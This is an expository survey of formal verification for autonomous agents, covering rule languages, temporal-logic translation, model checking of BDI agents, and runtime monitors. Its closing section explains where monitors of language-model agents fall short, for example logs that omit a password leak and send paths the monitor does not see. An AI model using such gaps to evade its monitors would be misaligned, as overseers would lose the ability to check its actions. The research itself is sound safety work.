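SLEEC, a rule language from the University of York, has the deadlines and formal semantics that ASL lacks. It is named for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns that its rules address. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) describe the language and its analysis tools in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*. They tried both on designs for a firefighting drone and for a robot that helps a physically impaired person living at home to dress.

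### The form of a rule

A SLEEC specification first lists what the agent can do and perceive. Events happen at a particular moment, such as a request to open the curtains. Measures are readings that the agent can take whenever it needs them, such as the room temperature or the user's level of distress. Each rule then names a triggering event, sometimes with a condition, and the response it calls for. The dressing robot's rule about curtains is typical:

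- When the user asks for open curtains, the robot opens them within 60 seconds,
- unless the user is underdressed, in which case it refuses within 30 seconds,
- unless the user's distress is above medium, in which case it opens them within 60 seconds after all.

The exceptions are called defeaters, and the last one whose condition holds decides the response. The curtains are therefore opened for a user who is both underdressed and very distressed. If the designers swapped the two exceptions, the same user would get a refusal. A defeater can also have no response, in which case it cancels the duty.

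A rule can include a fallback for a missed deadline. For instance, when the drone starts its camera near a person, it must sound an alarm within 2 seconds. If it doesn't, it must fly home. Like a sanction in ASL, the fallback specifies what follows a failure, but it is a further duty rather than a punishment.

The experts who wrote rules for the two agents had to give every ban a time limit, because a ban without one would disable a capability permanently. They also had to replace phrases such as "in a few minutes" with numbers, which meant deciding what the vague wording had left open.

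### What a rule means exactly

The tools translate each rule into tock-CSP, a process algebra that describes which events a process allows and in what order. An event called tock marks the passing of one time unit, here a second, so a deadline becomes a limit on the number of tocks before some other event.

The process for the curtain rule waits for a request, then reads the two measures before any tock can occur. If the user is underdressed and calm, it allows at most 30 tocks before the refusal, then goes back to waiting. A trace with a 31st tock before the refusal breaks the rule. The process also keeps the curtains closed until the refusal, because the rule mentions the event of opening them but this branch does not allow it. This restriction is easy to miss in the English version of the rule, and it affects some of the results below.

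### Conflicts that take time to appear

The tool looks for a conflict between two rules by running their processes in parallel, synchronised on every event they share. The FDR model checker then searches for a point where nothing more can happen or only time can pass.

Two of the drone's rules conflict in this way. After sounding its alarm, the drone must not fly home for 5 minutes, because its operators may be there and should not be exposed to the loud alarm. But if its battery becomes critical while the temperature is below 25 degrees, when a nearby fire is unlikely, it must fly home within a minute. FDR produced a trace in which the battery becomes critical at 20 degrees and the alarm sounds 13 seconds later. The drone must then fly home within the next 47 seconds, but the alarm rule forbids it from doing so for 5 minutes.

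ASL's check could flag this pair as an obligation against a ban, but it could not show when the two conflict, which affects the remedy. In FDR's trace, the drone could have avoided the conflict by flying home during the first 13 seconds. If the alarm sounds first and the battery becomes critical less than 4 minutes later, the drone cannot avoid the conflict, because the ban will outlast the one-minute deadline. Better planning would solve the first problem, but the second requires a change to the rules. SLEEC's definition of conflict covers both without distinguishing them.

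The tool also looks for redundant rules, which exclude only what another rule already excludes. For example, if one rule requires an alarm within 2 seconds, a second rule that requires the same alarm with no deadline is redundant.

### What the case studies found

Five experts in law, ethics, psychology and engineering wrote 13 rules for the drone and 14 for the robot. Getir Yaman and colleagues added 4 of their own for the drone and 7 for the robot.

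| | Drone | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules at the start | 17 | 21 |
| Conflicting pairs | 8 | 3 |
| Redundant pairs | 22 | 6 |
| Rules left after revision | 9 | 16 |
| Rules checked against the design | 2 | 5 |
| Rules the design broke | 1 | 1 |

The experts accepted every reported conflict and redundancy as real. The robot's conflicts arose mainly because different experts had written the same rule using different names for the same capability.

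The last two rows come from a different check, which compares the rules with a model of the agent's control software. Engineers draw the model as a state machine, and a program translates it into tock-CSP. The model complies with a rule if the rule allows each of the model's traces once events that the rule does not mention are removed. Few rules were checked this way because the experts were free to imagine capabilities that the modelled agents lacked.

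The drone's design failed because the drone always flew home on a critical battery, even when a person was near and the temperature was high. In that situation the rule required an alarm instead.

The robot's failure came from a conflict between two requirements. If the user abandons dressing, the robot has two minutes to agree on another attempt, and otherwise it must call support. It must also call support within a minute of a fall. FDR found a trace in which the user falls and dressing is then abandoned. Formally, the rule about abandoned dressing allows no support call until the two minutes are over, so the robot cannot get help for the fall in time. A domain expert judged the one-minute limit too strict, so it was relaxed. That removes the violation, but rewriting the rule about abandoned dressing would have made more sense, because few people would read the English version as a ban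 on calling for help after a fall.

The conflict check had found the rules about falls and abandoned dressing compatible, as its definition requires, because the user might agree to another attempt within the minute, which would lift the block on the call. If the experts added a third rule that the robot must not agree on another attempt for ten minutes after a fall, every pair of rules would still pass, but the three together could leave the robot with no permitted course of action. The tool compares only pairs, which the experts found easier to understand and which keeps the computation manageable. Of the 210 pairs among the robot's 21 rules, 49 needed checking, and the checks took less than 40 minutes in all. Longer deadlines take more computation, because the measures can change at every tock. When Getir Yaman and colleagues made all deadlines eight times longer, the redundancy check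 on the full set did not finish within six hours.

None of the checks can find a rule that is coherent but wrong, and the rule about falls seems to be one. It requires a support call within a minute, unless the user has not agreed to such calls, unless there is an emergency. Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that the robot needs the user's agreement only outside emergencies. But the last exception has no response of its own, so under the language's semantics it cancels the duty, and the rule as printed does not require the robot to call anyone in an emergency. The checks miss this because a rule that requires nothing cannot conflict with other rules, and every design complies with it. The experts could fix the rule by adding the support call after the last exception.

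This kind of analysis shows whether rules are consistent and what follows from obeying them. With a model of the agent, it also shows whether the design satisfies them. It gives no evidence about the running robot, whose code may differ from the state machine. The robot's measurements may also be wrong, particularly of something like distress, which it might have to infer from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice.

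### Norms that agents may break

A hospital cannot redesign a physician who breaks a rule the way engineers can redesign a robot. *Desen* (Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh, 2019) presents a method for verifying systems in which people, or software agents acting for them, may violate norms.

Their specifications have two tiers. The technical tier consists of mechanisms, such as a password check, that determine what the software lets an agent do. The social tier consists of norms, each specifying who is accountable to whom. A physician may have a commitment to the hospital to operate in an emergency, or be prohibited from disclosing patients' records. An authorisation makes the party that grants it accountable. If the hospital authorises a physician to read a record and its software then locks her out, the hospital has violated the norm. In ASL, by contrast, a permission only gives the agent a choice.

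The main example is a hospital that brings in outside physicians during a national emergency. Nobody may pass a patient's record to third parties without consent, but physicians must be able to inform the family of a patient who cannot consent. The first specification prohibits all sharing without consent, so it meets the first requirement and fails the second. Kafalı and colleagues repair it with design patterns, which are standard ways of changing norms and mechanisms. One pattern relaxes the prohibition during emergencies. Another adds a prohibition that makes the outside physicians accountable if they pass the information on.

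A model checker then tests whether each requirement is eventually met on every path from states in which all the norms are satisfied. Paths on which somebody has violated a norm do not count against the specification, so the proof shows only that the hospital meets its requirements when everyone complies.

Unlike a model of perfectly obedient agents, this model still includes violations, because mechanisms alone determine which actions are possible. This lets a designer check whether a requirement follows from the mechanisms and the assumptions about the setting, without any norms. If it does, no disobedient agent can defeat it. If it follows only when the norms are added, it depends on compliance by the person the norm applies to. A model of perfectly obedient agents would not show the difference between a secret that software protects and one that depends on a physician's discretion.

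Kafalı and colleagues simulated a community of 100 residents and one hospital to estimate the effects of norm violations. The hospital's own physicians complied with norms 90% of the time and outside physicians 70% or 90%, while mechanisms were available 70% or 90% of the time. A design that relied on norms alone averaged 0.97 unauthorised disclosures. A mixed design, in which software blocked the online publication of records and norms covered the rest, averaged 0.19, a statistically significant difference.

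On average, fewer residents survived with mechanisms alone (34) than with norms alone (57) or the mixed design (59), because treatment suffered whenever a mechanism was down. The differences in survival were not significant in pairwise tests, and they depend on the assumption that hospital software is down 10% to 30% of the time.

Kafalı and colleagues also gave computer science graduate students a tutorial on norms and asked them to write specifications from short English descriptions. On average, 62% of the norms written by students without the design patterns matched the researchers' own solutions, compared with 67% for students who had them, but the difference was not significant. A model checker would have analysed the mistaken norms in the same way as the correct ones.

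### One sentence, three formulas

Some of these mistakes begin in the English. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGuard*, give the example "every request is followed by a grant", which has at least three readings. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a common language for model checking, can express each of them. In LTL, G means "always", X means "at the next step" and F means "now or at some later step". The table shows how each formula treats a single request with a single grant:

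| Formula | Grant in the same step | Grant in the next step | Grant five steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(request → grant) | Allowed | Violation | Violation |
| G(request → X grant) | Violation | Allowed | Violation |
| G(request → X F grant) | Violation | Allowed | Allowed |

If a system grants requests immediately, it satisfies the first formula but breaks the other two, although all three look like faithful translations. The third formula does not require a grant for each request, since one grant after ten requests satisfies it. The choice of formula also affects what a monitor can enforce, because the first two are safety properties and the third is a liveness property. Andresel and colleagues conclude that no translation is absolutely correct, because the right one depends on what the writer meant. The same is true of rule sets written for benchmark tests.

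### Structured English

One solution is to restrict the English that engineers use. With FRET, a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center, engineers write requirements in structured English, where each phrase has one fixed meaning, and the tool produces the formula. A requirement can state the mode of operation in which it applies, a condition, the component concerned, the timing and the response.

The language distinguishes, for example, between "upon", the moment a condition becomes true, and "whenever", every moment it is true. Suppose a vehicle strays onto a runway and stays there for a minute, and a detector must report it within 10 seconds. A detector that reports the vehicle only once, when it arrives, meets the "upon" version of the rule but fails the "whenever" version, which requires a report within 10 seconds after every moment in that minute.

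*Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) adds probabilities to requirements, because a component that learns from data can't be required to be right every time. It places the probability after the condition, so that it applies only to the response. Suppose a detector must report a stray vehicle with a probability above 99.99%, and vehicles stray onto the runway in one landing out of 100,000. If the probability covered the whole sentence, a detector that never reported anything would pass, because "if there is a vehicle, the detector reports it" is true of every landing without a vehicle, and those make up 99.999% of the total.

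They tested their translation on more than 7,000 randomly generated models and found a mistake in an early version. A requirement for a particular mode applied only if the mode eventually ended, so it did not apply to a system that entered the mode and never left it. The formulas looked so similar that even a reader with their experience of formal logic could easily have missed the difference.

The extended language could express 334 (85%) of 391 requirements from published work and an industrial project. Most of the rest needed time limits or nested conditions that FRET does not support, such as requiring an event between 0.5 and 2 time units from now. The language could express all 21 requirements from the industrial project, which concerned an aircraft that taxis, takes off and lands by itself. Confirming that the formulas matched the company's intentions still took about 30 hours of discussion,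 or almost an hour and a half per requirement.

### Translation by language models

Language models can translate ordinary English into linear temporal logic without first putting it in a structured form. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate each of 15 requirements from real and student projects five times, and marked the 450 formulas by hand. The success rate on a single attempt ranged from 63% for GPT-5-mini to 83% for GPT-5.2.

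The hardest requirement was a short one that allowed manual override of a system except under two named conditions. Only 17% of attempts were correct. A typical wrong formula permitted override when neither condition held but did not forbid it when either did, so a system that always permits override would satisfy the formula. Another difficult requirement allowed only the person who started a call to talk, while everyone else could only listen. Many formulas covered the speaker or the listeners but not both, and 27% of attempts were correct.

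A syntax checker would catch few of these mistakes. Newcomb and Ochoa counted 2 cases of incorrect syntax, compared with 32 in which part of the requirement was missing and 23 in which the formula could be true even though the system violated the requirement. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) lists similar failures, including omitted parts and formulas that fit only the common cases.

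Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, ran a larger test with 1,475 formulas, each described in four ways. With a few worked examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 produced an equivalent formula 69% of the time and GPT-5.5 67%. Success fell as the formulas became more complex. A program generated the formulas at random, so many were probably stranger than anything an engineer would write, and the rates may not carry over to real rules.

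Some of the apparent errors also came from the English descriptions. The researchers reviewed those that every model had failed on and rewrote 29% of all the paraphrases in the benchmark, which raised the average success rate by about 10 percentage points. Newer models have already overtaken those in both studies and will probably make fewer mistakes. But even a perfect translator could not tell from "every request is followed by a grant" alone which of the three readings its author meant.

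Andresel and colleagues check whether a set of translated formulas can all be true together. This can expose a bad translation only if it contradicts another formula, and the faulty override formula would probably pass. Bayat and colleagues use a program with fixed rules to turn each formula back into English, then ask the user to confirm the English version. Mavridou and colleagues recommend that the language model write structured English, which FRET then translates into a formula. In one of their projects, this was more accurate than having the model write the formula directly, but they give no figures. The model can still misread the requirement, but the engineer can look for the mistake in a sentence instead of a formula.

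## Proofs about agents whose reasoning is programmed

The SLEEC tools check an agent's design but not the program it runs. If the agent's reasoning is a program that people can read, a model checker can examine the reasoning itself. NASA did part of this in 1997, with an agent that later flew a spacecraft.

### The Remote Agent

The Remote Agent controlled the space probe Deep Space 1 for parts of one week in May 1999. One component turned mission goals into plans, an executive carried out the plans by commanding the spacecraft, and a third component diagnosed faults. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues checked part of the executive two years before the flight.

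The executive ran many tasks at once, and one might try to turn a camera on while another tried to turn it off. Each task therefore had to lock any condition it was meant to bring about, such as "camera on", in a shared table. A background process called the daemon slept until something changed, then woke and compared the table with the recorded state of the spacecraft. If a locked condition no longer held, the tasks that relied on it had to stop.

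Havelund and colleagues rewrote this part by hand, turning about 3,000 lines of LISP into 500 lines in the input language of the model checker SPIN. They kept the operations on the lock table, dropped most other details and limited the number of tasks. They then stated a safety property, that a task must release all its locks before it ends, and a liveness property, that whenever a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it must eventually stop.

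The attempt to prove these requirements exposed five errors. One broke the rule about releasing locks, three broke the rule about stopping tasks, and the last only made the program run some code twice. The first four were concurrency errors, which appear only when processes interleave in certain orders. In one of them, the daemon checked for new events, found none and began going to sleep. If a condition failed between the check and the sleep, the signal came too early to wake the daemon, and it missed the failure. Havelund and colleagues suggested making the check and the sleep a single step that no other process could interrupt.

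The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of Monday, 17 May 1999. By seven the next morning it had met 70% of its objectives, but the executive was stuck. Two of its processes had deadlocked, each waiting for an event that only the other could produce. The cause was the same gap between checking and sleeping, in another part of the software. The team found it that afternoon and met the remaining objectives in a six-hour run on Friday. They also wrote a patch, but the mission decided not to send it because nobody had tested it enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur.

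The check in 1997 could not have caught this error, because programmers wrote the faulty code afterwards. To find out whether model checking could have caught it, Havelund's group took the source code that Friday. They knew only that the failure involved communication between two processes. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines by eye. Others modelled those lines without being told where the suspected error was, and by Sunday morning a model checker had found the deadlock. The experiment was not fully blind, because people in both groups recognised the pattern from 1997.

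More than 300 hours of ordinary testing on the flight system testbed had missed the deadlock. Muscettola, a member of the team, told the journalist McHale that they had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it. If the flight had been another run of the same kind, 3,000 clean runs would have been good evidence that the program fails in fewer than about one in a thousand runs. But the order in which processes run depends on the machine and on whatever else it is doing. The testers did not control that order, whereas a model checker tries every order the model allows.

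In their work on the Remote Agent, Havelund and colleagues checked a simplified copy of the program and never proved that the simplifications preserved every error. They also checked the machinery that carries out decisions, but not the decisions themselves.

### Separating the decision-maker

A group centred on the University of Liverpool set out to check agents' decisions using the actual program. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) outlines the method, and *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) gives the technical detail.

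The method starts with an architecture that separates control from decision-making. In an unmanned aircraft, an autopilot can keep the aircraft on course with standard control mathematics, while a separate agent chooses the destination and decides how to respond to unexpected events. A translation layer between them turns measurements into statements, so a reading such as "thruster fuel pressure is 65.3" may reach the agent as "a thruster is broken". The agent then reasons about a limited number of true-or-false statements, which makes an exhaustive search conceivable.

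Engineers write the agent in the BDI (belief-desire-intention) style. Beliefs are statements the agent has stored about itself and its surroundings, and they may be false. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. The Liverpool group uses a BDI language called Gwendolen, in which each plan has a trigger (a new goal or belief), a guard (a condition on what the agent believes or wants) and a body (a list of what to do).

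Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that searches a grid of squares for a person buried by an earthquake. One of its plans is:

`+!leave : {B at(X,Y), B human(X,Y)} ← +found`

This plan applies when the robot has the goal of being able to leave and believes that it is at square (X,Y) and that a human is there. The robot then adds the belief that it has found someone. Another plan sends the robot to an unchecked square if it sees nobody, and a third lets it leave once it believes the whole area is empty. The robot repeatedly reads its sensors, updates its beliefs, chooses an intention and carries out the next step of a matching plan.

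### Checking beliefs and intentions

The requirements use linear temporal logic, with □ written for G ("always") and with extra operators such as B and I for the agent's beliefs and intentions. These refer to the program's own data. B f is true if f follows from the beliefs the agent has stored, and I f is true if f is one of its goals and it has selected a plan for achieving it. One requirement for the search robot is:

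□(B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))

Whenever the robot believes it can leave, it also believes that it has found the person or that the area is empty.

AJPF, the group's model checker, tests such a formula by running the Gwendolen program itself on a modified Java virtual machine that can return to any earlier choice and take the other branch. Each time the robot consults its sensor, the answer may be "human" or "no human", and AJPF follows both. If any branch violates the formula, AJPF returns that run as a counterexample. Users don't have to rewrite the agent in another language, a step that Havelund and colleagues took.

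This check needs almost no assumptions about the world, since it covers every answer the sensor could give. For the same reason, it cannot show that the robot will find anyone. Dennis and colleagues get that result by adding assumptions openly, after the model checking. AJPF had established that if the robot never believes it sees the human, it eventually believes it has been to every square of a three-by-three grid. They then assume that:

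- the robot believes it sees the human exactly when the two are in the same square,
- the robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there,
- the human stays in one square.

Suppose the robot never believed it saw the human. The result from AJPF implies that it would at some point believe it was in the human's square. Its movement is accurate, so it would really be there, and its accurate sensor would then make it believe it saw the human. This contradicts the supposition, so at some point the robot believes it sees the human, and since the sensor is accurate, it has found them.

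The argument fails if the human can move, because the robot and the human might keep missing each other. Dennis and colleagues point out that they had to state explicitly the assumption that the human stays still. In a single large model of robot and rubble, it could have stayed hidden in the code. Control engineers can test the assumptions about sensors and motors with their own methods, and if the motors change, nobody has to check the agent again.

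The same approach extends to teams. A second robot lifts rubble when the searcher reports finding a person. AJPF can check each robot separately, and the two results combine if every message arrives.

Failed proofs are also useful because they can reveal bugs. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe a satellite agent that had to return to its path after a broken fuel line knocked it off course. When they tried to prove that it would always get back under suitable conditions, they found several bugs. In one, a request to move elsewhere arrived during the repair, and the satellite tried to go to two places at once.

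### A rule of the air

The same article reports a study of an unmanned aircraft and three of the Rules of the Air that govern human pilots in the UK. One rule requires two aircraft that approach head-on, with a danger of collision, to turn right. As a formula, it became:

□(B objectIsApproaching → B direction(right))

The agent ran alongside a simulated sensor unit, a navigation manager and an air traffic controller. AJPF looked for a reachable state in which the agent believed that something was approaching head-on but did not believe that its own direction was to the right. It found none, so the agent satisfies the formula in that environment.

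Unlike the rule, the formula does not mention danger, so the agent must turn right for every approach that its sensor unit reports. It also leaves no time between noticing the other aircraft and turning. Most importantly, it concerns only what the agent believes, so an aircraft with a jammed rudder would satisfy it as long as the agent believed the turn had worked.

Another of the three rules requires aircraft near an aerodrome to make all turns to the left unless told otherwise. Taken literally, the two rules conflict when aircraft meet head-on near an aerodrome. The formula for left turns reduces this problem by covering only turns made for navigation:

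□((B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise) → ¬B direction(right))

The agent violates this formula if it starts an evasive right turn near an aerodrome while still believing that it is changing heading for navigation. It can satisfy both formulas only if it drops that belief when it begins to evade. A human pilot would probably never notice the problem, but a programmer has to resolve it. Fisher, Dennis and Webster mention that verification can expose inconsistencies in the rules themselves.

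### Vehicles in a platoon

*Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), from the same group, gives a better idea of how demanding these proofs are. In a platoon, a professional drives the lead vehicle and the others follow automatically. The group wrote Gwendolen agents that handle joining and leaving.

To join in the middle, a vehicle sends a request to the leader, which instructs the vehicle behind the intended gap to drop back. Once the gap is open, the leader sends an agreement. The driver then changes lane by hand. The agent switches the speed control to automatic, and then the steering once the vehicle is close enough to the one in front.

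The central safety property is that the agent never starts a lane change unless it believes it has the leader's agreement. Kamali and colleagues also proved liveness properties, which rule out an agent that satisfies the safety property by never joining a platoon. For example, an agent in the wrong lane eventually starts the lane change if its request leads to an agreement.

The agent has only 28 beliefs, 12 goals and 14 actions or messages, but AJPF still could not check it against every combination of inputs. Kamali and colleagues therefore supplied only the combinations that the vehicle and the other agents could plausibly produce, and acknowledged that the proof does not cover completely unanticipated input. AJPF also does not model time and is too slow to check several vehicles at once, so they checked timing and multi-vehicle behaviour with Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks.

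| | Remote Agent in SPIN | One platoon agent in AJPF | Leader and three followers in Uppaal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool checked | Hand-written model | The actual agent program | Model derived from the program, finished by hand |
| Size | 3,000 to 200,000 states | 1,396 states | 29 locations for each follower's agent |
| Running time | 0.5 to 20 seconds | About 20 minutes | Under 3 seconds |

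The 20-minute figure may be too low. An earlier version of the study, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), reported around 12 hours for the agent check, and the conclusion of the 2017 version still mentions 12 hours for some properties. AJPF is slow because it runs the real program through an interpreter, on a virtual machine that is itself slow.

To get from the program to the Uppaal model, Kamali and colleagues removed everything internal to the agent and kept only what it receives and sends. This left 650 of the 1,396 states empty. Deleting those and merging equivalent states brought the total to 174, then 89 and finally 34, from which they built the Uppaal version by hand. In that model, they proved that the leader never sends an agreement before the gap is open, and that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds. (The times they list for the individual steps add up to between 30 and 70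 seconds, so the model seems to contain delays that the paper does not describe.)

The two sets of results can be combined because no requirement mixes beliefs with deadlines and the agent's own reasoning takes practically no time. For the check in AJPF, Kamali and colleagues removed the time limits from the models of the vehicle and the communications, so a reply due within 3 seconds became one that arrives eventually. The looser model allows every behaviour the original allows and more, so a property that holds for all behaviours of the looser model also holds for the original.

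The argument requires that the model include everything that can happen. In the first version, however, every request to change lane succeeded, so AJPF never explored a failed lane change, and nobody noticed that the agent had no plans for one. A simulation revealed the gap, and Kamali and colleagues then corrected both the model and the agent. If an abstraction leaves out possible events, an otherwise faultless proof can miss errors, and another proof that uses the same abstraction would miss them too.

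The method also could not handle much larger programs. Kamali and colleagues wanted to add two procedures, one to keep the platoon safe during a recoverable communication delay and one to dissolve it after an unrecoverable one. With both in the program, AJPF could not verify any property. The published results therefore assume reliable communication.

Reusing earlier proofs can save effort. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) adds a controller for the space around each vehicle. A vehicle reserves the stretch of road it occupies and the stretch it needs for braking. Before changing lane, it claims a stretch in the next lane, and it turns the claim into a reservation only if it considers the change safe. The paper does not repeat the earlier checks on the agent, because a controller that only restricts what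 the system can do cannot create a new violation of a safety property. Such a controller could still bring the system to a standstill, so the paper proves separately that the system does not deadlock.

In one place the paper describes the agent's code as unchanged, and in another as having "only minor changes". A proof about a program covers only the version that the model checker ran, so someone would have to show that any changes do not affect the proved properties.

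### Right decisions and right outcomes

All these proofs concern what the agent decides given its beliefs. A traditional safety proof establishes □¬bad, meaning that the bad event never happens. Because no model of the real world is exact enough to guarantee outcomes, Dennis and colleagues instead prove □B¬bad, meaning that the agent always believes the bad event is not happening.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster also defend the change by comparing agents with people. We regard a pilot as acting safely if she considers the available information and competently picks the safest option, even if an instrument misleads her. They consider it most important to rule out an agent that knowingly chooses danger, and they treat the accuracy of its beliefs as a separate question. They add that safety assessments of aircraft usually assume that the pilot means well, whereas a program's intentions can be inspected.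 This is part of their case for using such proofs in certification.

After an accident, the distinction helps whoever is accountable for the agent determine whether the fault lay in its decisions or its sensors. But an aircraft can still hit someone when its agent decides correctly, so an owner who is liable for outcomes needs evidence about both the decisions and the sensors.

Checking the agent's beliefs does not always reveal much about its competence, either. The search robot believes the area is empty if no square on its map remains to be marked as empty. If somebody forgets to load the map, there are no squares to mark, so the robot immediately believes the area is empty and leaves without searching. It still satisfies the formula that it may leave only if it believes it has found the person or believes the area is empty. The decision is correct given what the robot believes, so the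 separate analysis of its beliefs would have to catch this error.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster could not prove that the satellite stays on its path, since a leak can always push it off. They could prove that if the agent believes it is off the path, it eventually intends to return. The satellite depends on its sensors to detect the deviation and on its thrusters to get back.

### How many tests would do instead

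An owner who chooses to test the agent instead, given these limits, faces an enormous number of possible runs, because BDI agents are built to recover from failure by trying another plan. Winikoff and Cranefield analysed this in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (2014), and a small calculation shows the effect.

Suppose an agent has two plans for every goal and may try either one first. Each plan has two steps. The steps are further goals, except at the lowest level, where they are actions that can succeed or fail. A plan stops at its first failed step, and the agent then either gives up on that goal or tries the other plan.

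| Levels of goals | Actions in the program | Possible runs if the agent gives up | Possible runs if it tries the other plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 10,376 |
| 3 | 64 | 560 | About 2.2 quadrillion |

With three levels, the agent that gives up is easy to test completely, but completely testing the one that doesn't would take about 70 years at a million tests a second.

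Testers could see each of the 64 actions succeed once and fail once in at most 128 runs, but those runs could easily miss an error that depends on a combination of events, such as the new orders that reached the satellite in the middle of a repair. A model checker does better because many runs pass through the same states, and it needs to explore each state only once. This advantage shrinks as the agent stores more beliefs, since two situations count as the same state only if all the stored information matches. The platoon agent reached the limit of this advantage when it was given two more procedures.

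Testing also remains necessary for whatever the proof assumes, as the missing plans for failed lane changes showed.

### Where the method still applies

These studies do not apply to language-model agents, which have no written plans for AJPF to run. The method still suits systems whose owners will accept a hand-written decision-maker so that they can inspect it.

The nuclear industry may be one such owner. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose that a BDI agent should make a robot's executive decisions, while machine learning does narrower jobs such as classifying camera images. Their example is a rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste, measures radiation and keeps its distance from the steel drums. If the agent is written in Gwendolen, AJPF can check its program before the rover enters the store,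 so the check doesn't slow the rover in operation.

The stored beliefs and plans would also let the rover explain its choices. An inspector could ask why it cannot go to a certain point, and the agent would try out the instruction internally and report that the point is too close to a drum. Each question tests only one case, whereas AJPF could cover every case in its model, but an inspector can ask questions without training in logic. Luckcuck and colleagues had not built the system when they wrote. In their design, the agent would still depend on other software to detect the drums, and a proof about the agent's decisions would not show that this software detects them correctly.

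## Proofs about the software around a language model

Unlike a BDI agent, a language-model agent has no prewritten plans for a model checker to examine. Its next action depends on billions of numbers learned in training, and nobody can tell from them what it would do in each situation. People can still prove things about whatever lies between the model and the world: a plan the model writes before acting, the tool calls it makes, and the ordinary code that carries out those calls.

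In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) describe the "program" of a language-model agent as scattered across prompts, tool definitions, memories, policies and workflow code. Pieces that look harmless separately can cause a failure when combined. For example, a prompt may tell the agent to issue refunds even though it has no tool that reports whether the returned item has arrived.

They don't think randomness is the main difficulty. Nobody can predict in what order a computer's scheduler will run its processes either, and engineers build dependable software on top of schedulers by limiting what they may do. But Barke and Murali name three assumptions of ordinary program analysis that do not carry over to agents:

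- **The program is fixed before it runs.** An agent may revise its memory, plans or instructions as it works, or write new code and run it. A check made beforehand may therefore cover a program that no longer exists.
- **Basic statements are definitely true or false.** A rule for a cooking agent might forbid rotten food, but a fallible model may have to decide whether the food is rotten.
- **Each run has one correct description.** The same run can produce several different logs, and monitors that read them may disagree about whether the agent broke a rule.

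The last of these is the least obvious. Suppose a rule says that nobody may acquire a file twice without a release in between. An agent acquires the file, then hands the work on it to a sub-agent. Two programmers could record this run differently:

| Log A | Log B |
|---|---|
| Agent acquires the file | Agent acquires the file |
| Agent releases the file | Sub-agent acquires the file |
| Sub-agent acquires the file | Sub-agent releases the file |
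| Sub-agent releases the file | Agent releases the file |
| **Rule kept** | **Rule broken** |

The same things happened to the file in both cases. The programmers disagree only about whether delegating the work counts as giving up the file. Barke and Murali conclude that the method of turning a run into a log needs its own formal definition. Without one, a proof that the agent keeps the rule doesn't show that it kept the rule in any particular run.

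A log can also omit the action that breaks the rules. If it records only reading and sending email, an agent that reads a message, leaks a password and then sends a proper reply will appear to have followed the rules. Barke and Murali suggest forbidding everything the designers haven't listed, as ASL's closed-world rule does. This helps only if the leak passes through something the monitor can detect.

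### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what is possible for a monitor that watches a program's steps and halts the program when it is about to break a policy. Such a monitor knows only what has happened so far in the current run, which restricts the policies it can enforce in three ways:

- It must judge each run by itself, because it cannot see what the program would have done in other circumstances.
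- If it rejects the beginning of a run, it must reject every continuation. It can't let a bad beginning pass in the hope of a good ending, because the program might stop before getting there.
- It must reject every bad run after a finite number of steps.

Any policy that meets these conditions is a safety property, so a monitor of this kind cannot enforce liveness. Schneider gives the example of a seller that must serve a customer who has paid. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else after the payment, but it cannot make the seller serve the customer.

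A monitor cannot enforce every safety property, because it can detect some violations but not prevent them. For example, it cannot enforce a policy that no user may wait more than 60 seconds, because it cannot stop time from passing. If the limit is instead 60 steps of the program, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before step 61.

Policies about information flow fail for a different reason. Whether a secret influenced an email depends on what the email would have said if the secret had been different, so checking this requires comparing runs. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter policy, such as a ban on sending any message after reading a file, but this blocks many harmless messages along with the leak.

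The result also assumes that the monitor sees every relevant step and that the program cannot tamper with the monitor. Schneider warns that a system may contain many ways to send a message, some deep inside it, and that a ban on sending must cover them all. Covering them all is manageable for an agent with a dozen fixed tools, but much harder for one that can type commands into a computer.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied monitors that can also suppress actions and insert others. Such a monitor can hold back a program's actions while the program continues as if they had taken place, then release them once the whole sequence is acceptable. This lets it enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do.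 Renewal properties include every safety property and some liveness properties.

One of the liveness properties requires any program that acts to eventually perform an audit. The monitor withholds all of the program's actions until the audit occurs. If it never occurs, no actions reach the outside world, and a run with no actions satisfies the property. The monitor therefore ensures compliance without making the program perform an audit.

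The monitor cannot enforce other liveness properties. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens, and it always opens the next file before closing the previous one. Every file is eventually closed, but some file is always open, so the monitor would never reach an acceptable point to release anything.

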